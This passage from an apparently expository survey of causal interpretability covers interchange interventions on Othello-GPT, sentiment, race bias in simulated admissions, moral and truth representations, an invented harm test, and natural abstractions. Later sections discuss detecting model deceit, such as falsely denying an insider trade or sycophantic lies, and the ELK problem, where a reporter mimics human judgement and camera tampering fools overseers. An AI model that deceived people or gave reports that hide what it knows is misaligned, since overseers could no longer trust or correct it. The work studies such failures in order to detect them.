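| INLP | Removal, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method was reliable in every layer. The non-linear methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in the last three. Stronger edits were more complete but did more damage to the other property. As *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out, a change in behaviour after such an edit could come from the damage instead of the intended change.

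AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, so the large gap between the two methods must come from how they use them. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal is the problem. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives a sentence with a plural subject, but no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. The checking probes weren't trained on activations of that kind, so removal may also score badly because the probes are unreliable on them.

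Newer methods may do better. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that its method for changing a property's value was more reliable than AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on most of its grammar tests, which used Llama-3-8B and the small model Pythia-70M.

The Othello studies did not report selectivity in this form, but their error count partly reflects it. An edit that accidentally changed other discs would often make the wrong moves legal and so raise the count. An average of 0.1 errors therefore suggests that edits rarely made accidental changes to squares that affect the next move, but it can't rule out changes elsewhere on the board.

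### Whether the network has a world model

Part of the dispute about Othello-GPT is over what counts as a world model. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, use the term for an internal representation from which the state of the world can be reconstructed. Othello-GPT clearly has one in this sense, at least for ordinary games. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) goes further, arguing that the probes and edits together justify saying the network systematically understands the game. A stricter definition would also require the network to get the consequences of every move right, including in unusual games.

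The basic result holds across several networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. The models learned similar features of the board, with up to 99% accuracy in a test that grounds those features without supervision.

Chawla and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by training networks on two games at once. In one pairing, the second game kept Othello's rules but scrambled which token stands for which square. The directions that represent the board in the two games at first appeared unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.03. After a single rotation in each layer, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. The network had learned the same arrangement of squares twice, which would be surprising if it were only tracking which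 tokens tend to follow others.

They also paired Othello with games that have different rules. In one, a move flips only the discs at the two ends of an enclosed row. In another, enclosed discs disappear. Directions from a probe trained on ordinary Othello could edit the network's board state in these games nearly as well as directions from probes trained on those games.

These results show that networks can represent a board and use it, but not that they update it as a person would, by applying the latest move to the previous position. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't work through a game of up to 60 moves one at a time. Nanda and colleagues found a direction that encodes which discs have just changed colour, and attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, but these findings don't fully explain how the network computes the board.

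Othello-GPT may rely on many local rules, such as "if A1 is mine, B1 is the opponent's and I have just played C1, then B1 changes colour". *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) used decision trees to identify neurons that follow rules. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) cites earlier work that found Othello-GPT's world model to be fragmented. Local rules can still produce an accurate board, but they may leave gaps where no rule applies.

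The network also doesn't always need the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the right moves could increasingly be read from an earlier layer than the full board could. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler rule may be enough. Edits to the board still worked in these positions, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988, which suggests that the network uses both methods. A high-level model that computes the board and then the legal moves would therefore be only a partial explanation.

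### Tests that leave the usual path

Good predictions on ordinary sequences are weak evidence of a coherent world model. If nearly every move in a game is legal, a network that ignores the board will rarely predict an illegal one. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, proposed two tests that compare whole sequences. As *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) describes them, the first checks whether a network treats histories alike if they lead to the same state. For example, two taxi routes that end at the same junction should allow the same next turns. The second checks whether the network distinguishes histories that allow different futures.

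Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes in New York. The networks gave good directions in normal use, but their implicit maps of the city were incoherent, and they failed when they had to handle detours. An accurate map would let a network find another way after an unexpected turn, but there is no reason to expect a network that has only memorized common routes to recover.

Balogh and Jelasity tested chess networks with an opponent that always makes legal moves but tries to provoke an illegal reply. A network is sound if it always answers a legal sequence of moves with a legal move, and none of the 24 networks they trained was sound. The table shows how often one of them, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move.

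| How the opponent chose its legal moves | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| The move the network considered most likely | 17.2 |
| The move the network considered least likely | 51.6 |
| The move that made a board probe most wrong | 54.1 |
| At random | 67.3 |
| The move that made an illegal reply most likely | 97.2 |

A single illegal move is enough to fail the soundness standard, so Othello-GPT, with an error rate of 0.01%, would fail too. The increase in the failure rate when someone looks for weaknesses is more informative.

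The third row gives evidence about whether the network uses the board that the probe reads. If it did, moves that made this board inaccurate should have caused many illegal replies, but they caused fewer than random moves did. The same was true of all 12 networks trained on random games. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probed board has no causal role in most of their networks. However, they probed the last layer, where the board may appear too late to affect the move. The successful edits to Othello-GPT changed several layers, including some well before the last.

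*MetaOthello* shows how a network can represent the board accurately for some sequences and poorly for others. Some sequences are legal both in ordinary Othello and in the game where enclosed discs disappear, but after about 12 moves they almost never occur in random games of the second kind. The network therefore predicts best by treating them as ordinary Othello. On these sequences, the layer-5 probe for the ordinary board was about 99% accurate, while the probe for the other game's board fell to about 67%. When Chawla and colleagues pushed the layer-2 activations towards the second game, the accuracy of that game's probe rose to 77%. The same probe is highly accurate on typical games of that kind, so validating it only on those games would not reveal that it fails on the shared sequences.

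## Testing for sentiment, race and harm

The rules of Othello settle who owns each disc, so researchers could check every edit against a correct answer. Nothing comparable settles whether an action was harmful. Researchers can still write a causal model with a variable for such a concept and test it with swaps, but several parts of the test become harder:

- People disagree about what values the variable has. A carry in addition is 0 or 1, but harm could be a yes-or-no matter, a matter of degree, or a name for several different things.
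- Annotators label the same text differently, so some examples have no agreed value.
- Few edits change only the concept. A story in which someone gets hurt usually also has a different tone and vocabulary.
- The right output after a swap is itself a judgement. In the addition example it followed from arithmetic, but the verdict on a changed story depends on someone's moral views.

### A direction for sentiment

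In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues began with texts whose sentiment was clear. They used a template for a short film review containing an adjective and a verb, either both positive ("incredible", "enjoyed") or both negative ("horrible", "hated"). The model had to complete a concluding sentence about the film.

They used five methods to look for a sentiment direction in the residual stream. DAS learned the direction along which swapping activations best reversed the model's conclusion. The other four methods used only the activations: the difference between the positive and negative averages, the line between two cluster centres, a linear probe, and the first principal component. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another, and at most 0.02 with a random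 direction.

The researchers then swapped the value along each direction between positive and negative texts in Pythia-1.4B. They used new template reviews and 460 pairs of phrases from real film reviews, all of which the model classified correctly without a swap. The table gives the share of answers that flipped at the best layer.

| Direction or subspace | Template reviews (%) | Real reviews (%) |
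|---|---|---|
| DAS, one dimension | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| DAS, three dimensions | 95.5 | 39.4 |
| Difference of averages | 81.8 | 17.4 |
| Linear probe | 86.4 | 16.8 |
| Clustering | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| First principal component | 72.7 | 12.3 |
| Random | 0.0 | 0.6 |

DAS learned its direction from a few dozen adjectives, so flipping half of the real reviews is a good result. The larger DAS subspace did worse on the reviews, probably because it fitted the template more closely.

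The high-level model here has only one variable, which determines the answer. In the template, the sentiment and the expected next word always change together, so a direction that encoded only the next word would also pass the test. Negated phrases give some evidence that the direction does more than mark individual words as positive or negative. At a word like "doubt" in "Don't doubt it", the value along the DAS direction was negative in GPT-2's first layer and had usually become positive by layer 10.

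Removing the sentiment direction reduced the model's above-chance accuracy on real reviews by 76%, and removing it only at commas accounted for nearly half of that loss. The model apparently sums up a clause's sentiment at the comma that follows, so an experimenter who swapped only the emotional words would miss part of the variable.

*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether a model's representation of sentiment also depends on how a text uses sentiment. If it does, one shared direction would be an incomplete description. Because two real reviews usually differ in much more than sentiment, the paper uses pairs of texts that present the same event, one positively and one negatively.

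### Restaurant reviews that people edited

Researchers can also get cleaner pairs by paying people to write them. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked crowdworkers to change one aspect of each (the food, service, ambiance or noise) while keeping everything else the same. In one illustration, a review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter, and the edited version calls the lobster terrible and leaves the rest alone. The resulting dataset contains 15,089 texts.

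Five crowdworkers also labelled each text, judging every aspect as positive, negative or not mentioned and giving the review one to five stars. At least three of the five agreed that the aspect had changed as intended for 99% of the edits, but at least three agreed on a star rating for only 88% of the texts.

Abraham and colleagues put every review with a disputed label in the training set, together with all its edited versions, so that the test set had clear answers. This makes scores easier to interpret but limits them to texts whose labels people agree on. Many workers also changed a large part of the text to make the intended edit, and some of those changes may have affected the rating in ways that the labels do not record.

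The researchers fine-tuned BERT to predict the star rating and compared changes in its predictions with changes in people's ratings. The table gives the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT gives service and ambiance more weight than people do, so an interchange experiment that took its predictions from people's ratings would count some successful swaps of the service variable as failures. The experiment would test what BERT does if its predictions came from BERT's own ratings of the edited reviews.

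CEBaB tests methods that estimate how editing a review would change a network's rating, without access to the edited review. It does not swap activations. A simple baseline did better than nearly all of the established methods. It finds another real review with the desired aspects and uses the network's rating of that review. Any method said to find a concept inside a network should at least beat this baseline.

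### Race in simulated admissions and hiring

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, used DAS on the applicant's race, a variable that does not appear explicitly in the prompt. They gave Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct profiles of invented university and job applicants whose names suggested a race. Admissions profiles also listed grades, student clubs and recommendation letters. The models had to answer "Yes" or "No".

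Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with White names and about 50% of those with Black names, although both groups' qualifications came from the same distribution. To test for a race variable, the researchers needed to predict Gemma's decision after each swap. Nobody knows what rule Gemma uses to weigh grades against letters, so they used its own decisions as the predictions. If the base profile belongs to Scott and the source profile to Deandre, the predicted output is Gemma's decision on Scott's profile with the name changed to Deandre.

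One example has a possible flaw. Gemma accepts Scott, who has good grades, and the source for the swap is Deandre, who has poor grades. The prediction is "No", but copying Deandre's poor grades or a finished rejection might also produce "No". Another example is more informative. Gemma rejects Gustavo, who has good grades, and the source is Mei, who has poor grades. The prediction is "Yes", which copying Mei's poor grades should not produce.

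At the last token, the best IIA in Gemma was 85% for admissions and 84% for hiring, with a subspace of 500 of the 2,048 dimensions. For LLaMA it was only 72–74%. In Gemma, swapping the subspace did better than swapping the whole vector at all 20 universities, so the subspace swap probably did more than copy finished decisions.

These scores do not establish that the variable is race, because the prediction comes from exchanging the whole name. A name can also suggest gender, age or social class, and a subspace that carried any of these would pass the test where they affect the decision. Testing sources with a different name but the same race would help, since a variable that represents only race predicts no change in the decision.

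Nguyen and Tan next replaced the activations in the subspace with their average over all races and measured how much bias remained. Their score is the standard deviation of the yes-or-no decision across four races for the same qualifications, averaged over profiles. It runs from 0, when race makes no difference, to 50. The table shows the results of using the subspace from the admissions task in other settings. The last column compares the average acceptance rate with the original one.

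| Setting | Bias before | Bias after | Change in acceptance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, profile in sentences | 13.5 | 5.8 | +5.0 |
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4.3 |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37.2 |
| Admissions, race stated instead of a name | 22.3 | 4.8 | +20.5 |

The bias score fell in every row, but some of these results are worthless because the acceptance rate also changed. With the bulleted list, Gemma's acceptance rate fell from about 41% to about 4%, and a model that rejects everyone has a bias score of zero. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the whole vector did about as well as averaging the subspace. Even the success in hiring is less impressive because a control that removed 500 random dimensions lowered the bias score too, to 4.0.

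Swaps transferred worse, and on bulleted lists and profiles that stated race, the subspace had no higher IIA than a random one. Nguyen and Tan conclude that the models represent race differently in different settings. But the subspace may hold how much a name counts for or against an applicant in one kind of prompt, rather than race itself, because that is all the training rewarded.

Gemma's decisions make this plausible. It admitted applicants with White names most often, but when the prompt stated the race and gave no name, it admitted only 19% of White applicants, compared with 57–71% of the others. The same variable would need to have opposite effects in the two settings. Surprisingly, subspaces from the list format and from profiles with a stated race partly transferred to the original prompts, so the failure is mainly in transferring from the original prompts.

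### Moral judgement, truth and deceit

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) built pairs of phrases to test why a model labels an act such as theft as wrong. The model might be detecting something specifically moral, evaluating conduct by any standard at all, or responding to the word "morally" in the question. Comforting a crying child differs morally from mocking one, while greeting the host of a party differs from avoiding the host in etiquette. Other pairs differ in prudence, taste or the quality of evidence.

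Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 for which at least four annotators chose the intended labels. The annotators agreed almost perfectly on which version was better (0.977 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement), but less on which standard made it better (0.738).

The researchers tested 14 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters. They had already found ten attention heads in each model that changed its answer when their outputs were copied from one version of a moral pair to the other. On the new pairs, those heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect for moral judgements as for other judgements. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it.

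The sparse autoencoder features mostly responded to the wording. In one model, features that seemed to detect morality had an average activation of 0.150 on moral prompts. Changing the last word from "morally" to "typically" lowered it to 0.007, and adding "morally" to neutral prompts raised it from 0.001 to 0.096.

The models did have some information about the category. When asked what a phrase was a matter of, they ranked the annotators' answer first among the words for the five standards 81–92% of the time. In seven of eight models, altering the direction for this category weakened moral judgements by 2–11%, more than it weakened other judgements. So the category plays a small causal role.

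Liga and colleagues grouped harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property and loyalty together as moral, so their results do not show whether any model has a separate variable for harm. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses that question more directly, using interventions to test whether different kinds of moral concern have their own directions. It relates the results to a dispute in psychology over whether morality has several foundations or is based on harm alone.

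A network may treat different kinds of truth differently, even though truth seems a less contested concept. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained linear probes on five kinds of statement in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and descriptions of ethical or unethical conduct. A probe trained on one kind worked well on the others, but was barely better than chance at detecting lies in which the model changed its answer to please the user. A probe trained on all the data did detect them, so there was a general direction that the probes trained on one kind of statement had missed.

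In Llama-3.1-8B, adding directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of a correct answer over an incorrect one by about 5% on average, while adding the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Both effects are small, but they fit the earlier finding that a probe can read a variable along a direction that the network doesn't use.

Tests for a representation of truth also have to rule out a representation of the answer word. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) removes a candidate direction while the model assesses a true statement and checks whether "Yes" becomes "No". Removing a direction for the word "yes" could have the same effect. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) controls for general disruption by measuring how much more an intervention changes the probability of correct tokens than of random ones.

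Deceit is hard to test for, starting with its definition. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) requires that a system misrepresent information it has, with the intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective, so a false statement alone is not enough. For example, a program could toss one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to announce a trade. It would be dishonest half the time but have no tendency to mislead.

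Shkolnikov suggests comparing two false answers. Denying a trade that took place protects the profit, but admitting to one that never happened brings no advantage. A model with a general preference for false answers should favour both, whereas a model that responds to the benefit of misleading people should favour only the denial. The two answers are effectively a counterfactual pair, since they separate two explanations that both predict the more worrying answer, the denial.

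### An invented test for harm

No published study appears to have run an interchange experiment on a written causal model of harm. The following invented example shows what such an experiment would involve.

Let C be true if an action has a bad outcome for someone, and let K be true if that person consented. The high-level model says that harm H is present if C is true and K is false. It answers "yes" to "Was it permissible?" if there is no harm, and "yes" to "Was it wrong?" if there is. The base and source are both neutrally worded:

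| | Story | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A company tests a skin cream on Kim, who agreed to it. She gets no rash. | Was it permissible? | yes |
| Source | A company tests a skin cream on Omar, who did not agree to it. He gets a rash. | Was it wrong? | yes |

If we copy H from the source, the high-level model classifies the test on Kim as harmful and answers "no", although the answer to both stories is "yes". Copying only C gives Kim a rash that she consented to risk, so the answer stays "yes". Copying only K removes her consent but gives her no rash, which is not harm by this definition, so the answer is still "yes". Copying the tone or the word "yes" doesn't change the answer either.

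The pair leaves open one other explanation, that the swapped activation carries the question. If it does, the network will be answering whether the harmless test on Kim was wrong, and its answer will also be "no". To test this explanation, we can add a pair whose source tells Omar's story but asks "Was it permissible?".

The table compares these pairs with a carelessly designed one. In that pair, neither Kim nor Omar agreed, only Omar gets a rash, both questions are "Was it permissible?", and the source describes the company as cruel.

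| What the swapped part carries | Main pair | Pair with the same question | Careless pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, H | no | no | no |
| Only the bad outcome, C | yes | yes | no |
| Only consent, K | yes | yes | yes |
| The tone | yes | yes | no |
| The answer word | yes | no | no |
| The question | no | yes | yes |

Only H predicts "no" for both of the careful pairs. With the careless pair, a part of the network that responds to words like "cruel" would get a perfect score as a detector of harm, and so would a part that holds the finished answer. Both would still get perfect scores if thousands of pairs of the same kind were added.

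A swap that only makes "no" more likely would still pass both careful tests, so the dataset also needs pairs for which H predicts "yes". These pairs start from a harmful base, whose answer is "no", and need two kinds of harmless source, because removing either the rash or the lack of consent removes the harm. A source in which someone agreed and got a rash rules out a swap of C alone, and one in which someone did not agree and got no rash rules out a swap of K alone.

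These pairs cannot show whether a location holds H or holds C and K separately. BERT's apparent variable for entailment had the same ambiguity until the researchers split its subspace. We could split the subspace here too and test each half with two harmless stories. In the base story, Kim did not agree and got no rash, while in the source story, Omar agreed and got one. Copying H from the source to the base should change nothing. Copying a half that carried only C would combine Omar's rash with Kim's lack of consent, and the answer to "Was it permissible?" would become "no".

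The results on moral judgement suggest one more control, because the swapped part might carry disapproval in general rather than harm. The control would use a source about a badly painted mural, with the question "Was it ugly?" and the answer "yes", which contains something to criticise but no harm to anyone. If swapping from this source made the model call the test on Kim impermissible, the variable would be broader than harm.

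### Testing rival definitions

The example has a particular definition built into it. According to that definition, consent removes harm altogether, and a company that secretly tests a cream on someone has done nothing impermissible if no rash appears. Many people would reject the second claim. These are three of the possible causal models:

| Causal model | Harm is present if | The action is permissible if |
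|---|---|---|
| Built-in | There is a bad outcome without consent | There is no harm |
| Outcome only | There is a bad outcome | There is no harm, or the person consented |
| Consent only | There is no consent | There is no harm |

The built-in and outcome-only models give the same verdict on every story, so questioning a network cannot show which model describes it. The models differ in whether consent prevents harm or makes harm acceptable. The main pair can distinguish them, because copying the harm variable should produce "no" if the built-in model is right and "yes" if the outcome-only model is right.

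The consent-only and built-in models both predict "no" for the main pair, but they give different verdicts on ordinary stories. A researcher can therefore check which model fits the network by asking it about a secret test that causes no rash. She should do this before making any swaps, because the predictions for copying C or K assume that the network combines C and K as the high-level model does.

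More detailed definitions of harm need more variables. If Kim already had a severe rash and the cream left her with a mild one, whether the outcome was bad depends on what we compare it with. A model that compares it with what would have happened otherwise needs a variable for Kim's skin without the cream, and testing that model requires sources that change only that variable.

When a network's verdicts match none of the proposed definitions of harm, the researcher can keep her definition and exclude the stories where the network's verdict differs from it. This tests whether the network has her concept of harm, at least in clear cases. She can instead take the predictions from the network's own answers, as Nguyen and Tan did, to test what the network uses to reach its verdicts, even if those verdicts are poor. A high score on this second test would therefore not make the variable safe to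 rely on for preventing harm.

### Questions with several acceptable answers

The right output is easy to specify for a yes-or-no question, but a model may have several reasonable ways to describe harmful conduct. *Concept Distributed Alignment Search for Faithful Representation Steering* (Bao, 2026) illustrates the problem with the question of which country New York is in, since "the U.S.", "the United States" and "America" are all correct. DAS usually trains on a single answer, whereas Concept DAS, a 2026 variant, compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

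Let b be the base, s the source, and y the answer that the swap should produce, with $y_{<k}$ for its tokens before position k. The positive term of the training objective is

$$D^+ = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} D_{JS}\left(p(\cdot \mid b, y_{<k};\ h \leftarrow h')\ \Vert\ p(\cdot \mid s, y_{<k})\right)$$

where $h \leftarrow h'$ marks the run with the swapped activation and $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero for identical distributions. At each token of the answer, the search thus tries to make the model's predictions on the base, after the swap, match its normal predictions on the source.

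Suppose we ask for one word to describe the company's conduct, and on the source the model gives "wrong" a probability of 50%, "unethical" 30% and "harmful" 20%. If a swap produces exactly these probabilities on the base, the Concept DAS term is zero. Ordinary DAS with "wrong" as its only correct answer would still have a loss of 0.69, and would keep adjusting the subspace to favor "wrong" over its synonyms, a preference unrelated to harm.

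Bao acknowledges that the objective works only if the model would normally give the predicted answer on the source. In the main harm pair, the source's answer is "yes" and the prediction is "no", so matching the source would train the swap to produce the wrong output. With the question about conduct, the source gives the right kind of answer, but harm and the answer words change together, as in the careless pair. Bao therefore now presents the method as a way to steer outputs rather than to locate variables inside a computation.

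A researcher could avoid this conflict by taking the probabilities from a third text. In the harm example, that text would be Kim's story rewritten so that she did not agree and got a rash, followed by the base's question. Nguyen and Tan's exchange of names works in a similar way, although they kept only the most likely answer. The method would depend on how well the rewritten story changed only harm.

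### What a low score would mean

As in the earlier tests, a low score for H could mean that the definition of H is wrong, that H is somewhere else in the network, or that the network has no such variable. Each possibility needs a different follow-up test.

The researcher can check the definition by scoring rival causal models on the same activations. If the outcome-only variable scores 90% and the one with consent built in scores 55%, the network probably represents bad outcomes and takes account of consent later. If every definition scores low, that suggests the problem is the location she tested or the form in which the network stores the variable. She can then try other layers and tokens, including punctuation, given the sentiment results.

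Showing that H is absent is much harder. The best evidence would be a search that finds C and K separately, with high scores in successive layers, and then finds the final answer without finding H in between. The successful swaps would show that the method works on these stories, and the network could be going directly from the facts to a verdict. Even then, H might exist briefly within a layer or in a non-linear form.

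When a prediction fails, people can also dispute whether the experimenter intervened on the intended variable. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) points out that a causal model makes testable predictions only with an account of which actions count as interventions on which variables. In its example, developers can try to make a language model more honest through several training procedures, and people have no shared intuition about whether these are the same intervention. For harm, if a swap changes H and also makes the language model more suspicious of companies, a defender of the causal model can say that the swap was not really an intervention on H. To prevent this, the researcher has to specify in advance what the swap must leave unchanged, and test that it does.

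## What the tests imply for finding human concepts in an AI's world model

Even a perfect score on the invented harm test would cover only one definition, one network and a set of stories about skin cream. People who hope to monitor or steer AI systems through human concepts need much more evidence than that. They rely on three premises, and a different kind of test is relevant to each.

| Premise | Test that bears on it |
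|---|---|
| Networks contain variables that play the causal role of human concepts | Interchange interventions on pairs that separate the concept from its rivals |
| Researchers can find these variables from examples that people can label | A search that uses such labels, scored on cases where the labels would be wrong |
| The correspondence holds in new situations and in more capable systems | A fixed alignment map applied to new kinds of input, and the same search repeated on stronger networks |

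Most published experiments test whether a concept has a causal role in the network. Alpaca's price comparison and Othello-GPT's record of who owns each disc both passed. However, several high-level models can fit the same network, and failing to find a variable doesn't show that it is absent. The evidence on new situations is mixed. The match between Alpaca and its causal model held when the researchers reworded the prompts, but Gemma's subspace for race did no better than a random one on bulleted lists. Few experiments use cases where people would give the wrong label.

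### Natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021), is one reason for optimism. A gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but its rotation angle is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. In a box of bouncing balls, chaos erases all information about the starting positions except conserved quantities such as the total energy. In both cases, a short summary contains all the information about the system that is relevant far away from it.

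Wentworth claims that most physical systems have such summaries, that these summaries are people's everyday concepts, and that many kinds of learning systems will learn roughly the same ones. If he is right, researchers can expect to find concepts like "tree" or "car" in almost any capable network.

His post proposes experiments but doesn't report any. One is to train a network in a simulated world with known abstractions, then look for those abstractions inside the network. Othello-GPT comes close to this, and it did learn the board. But a disc's colour and its owner summarise the board equally well once we know whose turn it is, so researchers could not have used the hypothesis to decide which one to look for.

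Commenters on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* raised other objections. One noted that cultures and academic fields use different abstractions even though human brains are nearly identical, and that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero. Another expected "tree" to be a natural abstraction but thought "justice" would depend partly on human instincts and evolutionary history. The concept of harm seems more like "justice" than "tree" in this respect.

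Wentworth replied that natural abstractions are approximately discrete. In this view, someone may lack the concept of snow but can't have a slightly different one, which is why people can learn a word from a few examples. This would make it much easier to find a concept from labelled examples. However, if the built-in and outcome-only definitions of harm are both natural abstractions, labelled verdicts still can't show which one a network uses.

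### Convergence between networks

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It found that vision models and language models represent the distances between items more similarly as the models get larger.

A common measure of similarity between two models counts shared neighbours. Suppose the three images closest to a wolf photo in a vision model show a dog, a fox and a coyote, and the three captions closest to the wolf's caption in a language model describe a dog, a fox and a sheep. The overlap is two out of three.

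Scores like this can rise with model size even when the models aren't converging. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, therefore compared them with the scores that random matching would give. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend with size largely disappeared for measures of global similarity but remained for shared neighbours. Larger models were more alike in which items they placed close together, but not in how close those items were.

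Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can remove the global trend when researchers apply it to the highest score over many layers. They consider global convergence an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that part of the agreement may be spurious correlation.

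All of these studies compare activations without changing them, so they have the same weakness as probes. Two networks could arrange the same sentences in the same way but use that arrangement differently. Networks could also converge on concepts that no human has. If networks do converge, a variable found in one would be a good guide to where to look in another, but researchers would still need to repeat the swaps there.

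### Concepts that people don't have

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that humans and machines have different concepts and propose inventing new words, both to teach human concepts to machines and to name machine concepts that people need to learn. In their demonstrations, one new word controls the length of a language model's responses and another makes the responses more varied. People already understand length and variety, so these examples don't test whether a new word can convey an unfamiliar machine concept.

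The chess program AlphaZero provides more direct evidence. It learned entirely by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that probes could accurately read many human chess concepts from its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players lack. Their 2023 preprint describes the method:

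1. They took two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, and kept the positions where the two preferred different moves.
2. In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. The researchers looked for a direction v in the activations that distinguishes them.
3. They tested whether each direction was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. It trained on some of these positions and then took a test on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
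4. They compared activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games with activations from the same number in human games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately, which removed another 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

For a plan that increases the concept, the search in step 2 solves

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \geq v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{for every } t$$

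where $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and a worse one. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values in v, favours directions that involve few neurons.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters. The researchers also found a rough sign that AlphaZero's games contain something new. In one late layer, the activations from its games spanned 8,269 dimensions, compared with 7,857 for human games, although the two sets of input positions spanned almost the same number.

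Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried again on further positions. All four improved. In one position, most players would continue on the kingside with a rook capture, while AlphaZero moves its queen to prepare a regrouping on the queenside.

No player could have written a high-level model of these concepts before the study, so a search limited to known chess ideas would have missed them. But the grandmasters could learn at least some of them from examples. The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had removed every concept that the student network didn't learn. Practice may also explain part of the improvement, since the researchers compared the players with their own earlier results.

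### What human labels can't separate

Even when people have the concept, their labels may not be enough to find it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond. A network predicts what a camera will show after a sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences that seem to keep the diamond safe. But a thief might tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the theft. To predict that image correctly, the network has to take the tampering into account.

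We would like to train a second component, the reporter, to answer whether the diamond is still there. People can supply the right answers for simple cases, but two kinds of reporter would fit all of those answers:

- A **direct translator** finds what the network represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video.

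The two give different answers only when a person would be fooled, and nobody can reliably label those cases. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes in training, the human simulator fits their labels better than the other does.

A direct translator is a kind of alignment map. For example, the network might represent what is at every point in space, and the translator would have to summarise this as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag".

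Interchange interventions have the same problem if the pairs come from human labels. Let D be true if the diamond is there, and let J be true if a person watching the video would think it is there.

| Scene | D | J |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | true | true |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | false | false |
| A thief takes it after tampering with the camera | false | true |

D and J lead to the same prediction for any pair made from the two ordinary scenes, so a subspace that carries J would score 100% on these pairs as a detector of theft. Only the tampering scene separates the two variables, and labelling it correctly requires knowing about the theft. A researcher can stage thefts that fool the labellers, but she can't stage ones that would fool her too, and those cases matter most when the system is more capable than she is.

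For harm, the rival variable is whether annotators would call an action harmful. Language models learn from human writing, so they may well represent what people would say as well as what is true. Leaving out disputed stories may remove some of the cases that could distinguish harm from annotators' judgments of it.

Making the reporter depend more on the network's internal state doesn't solve the problem either. ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to that state. A human simulator could earn that reward by using the state as a random seed to choose among situations consistent with the video. Its answers would then change with the network's activations without reporting what those activations represent.

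### Concepts found without a high-level model

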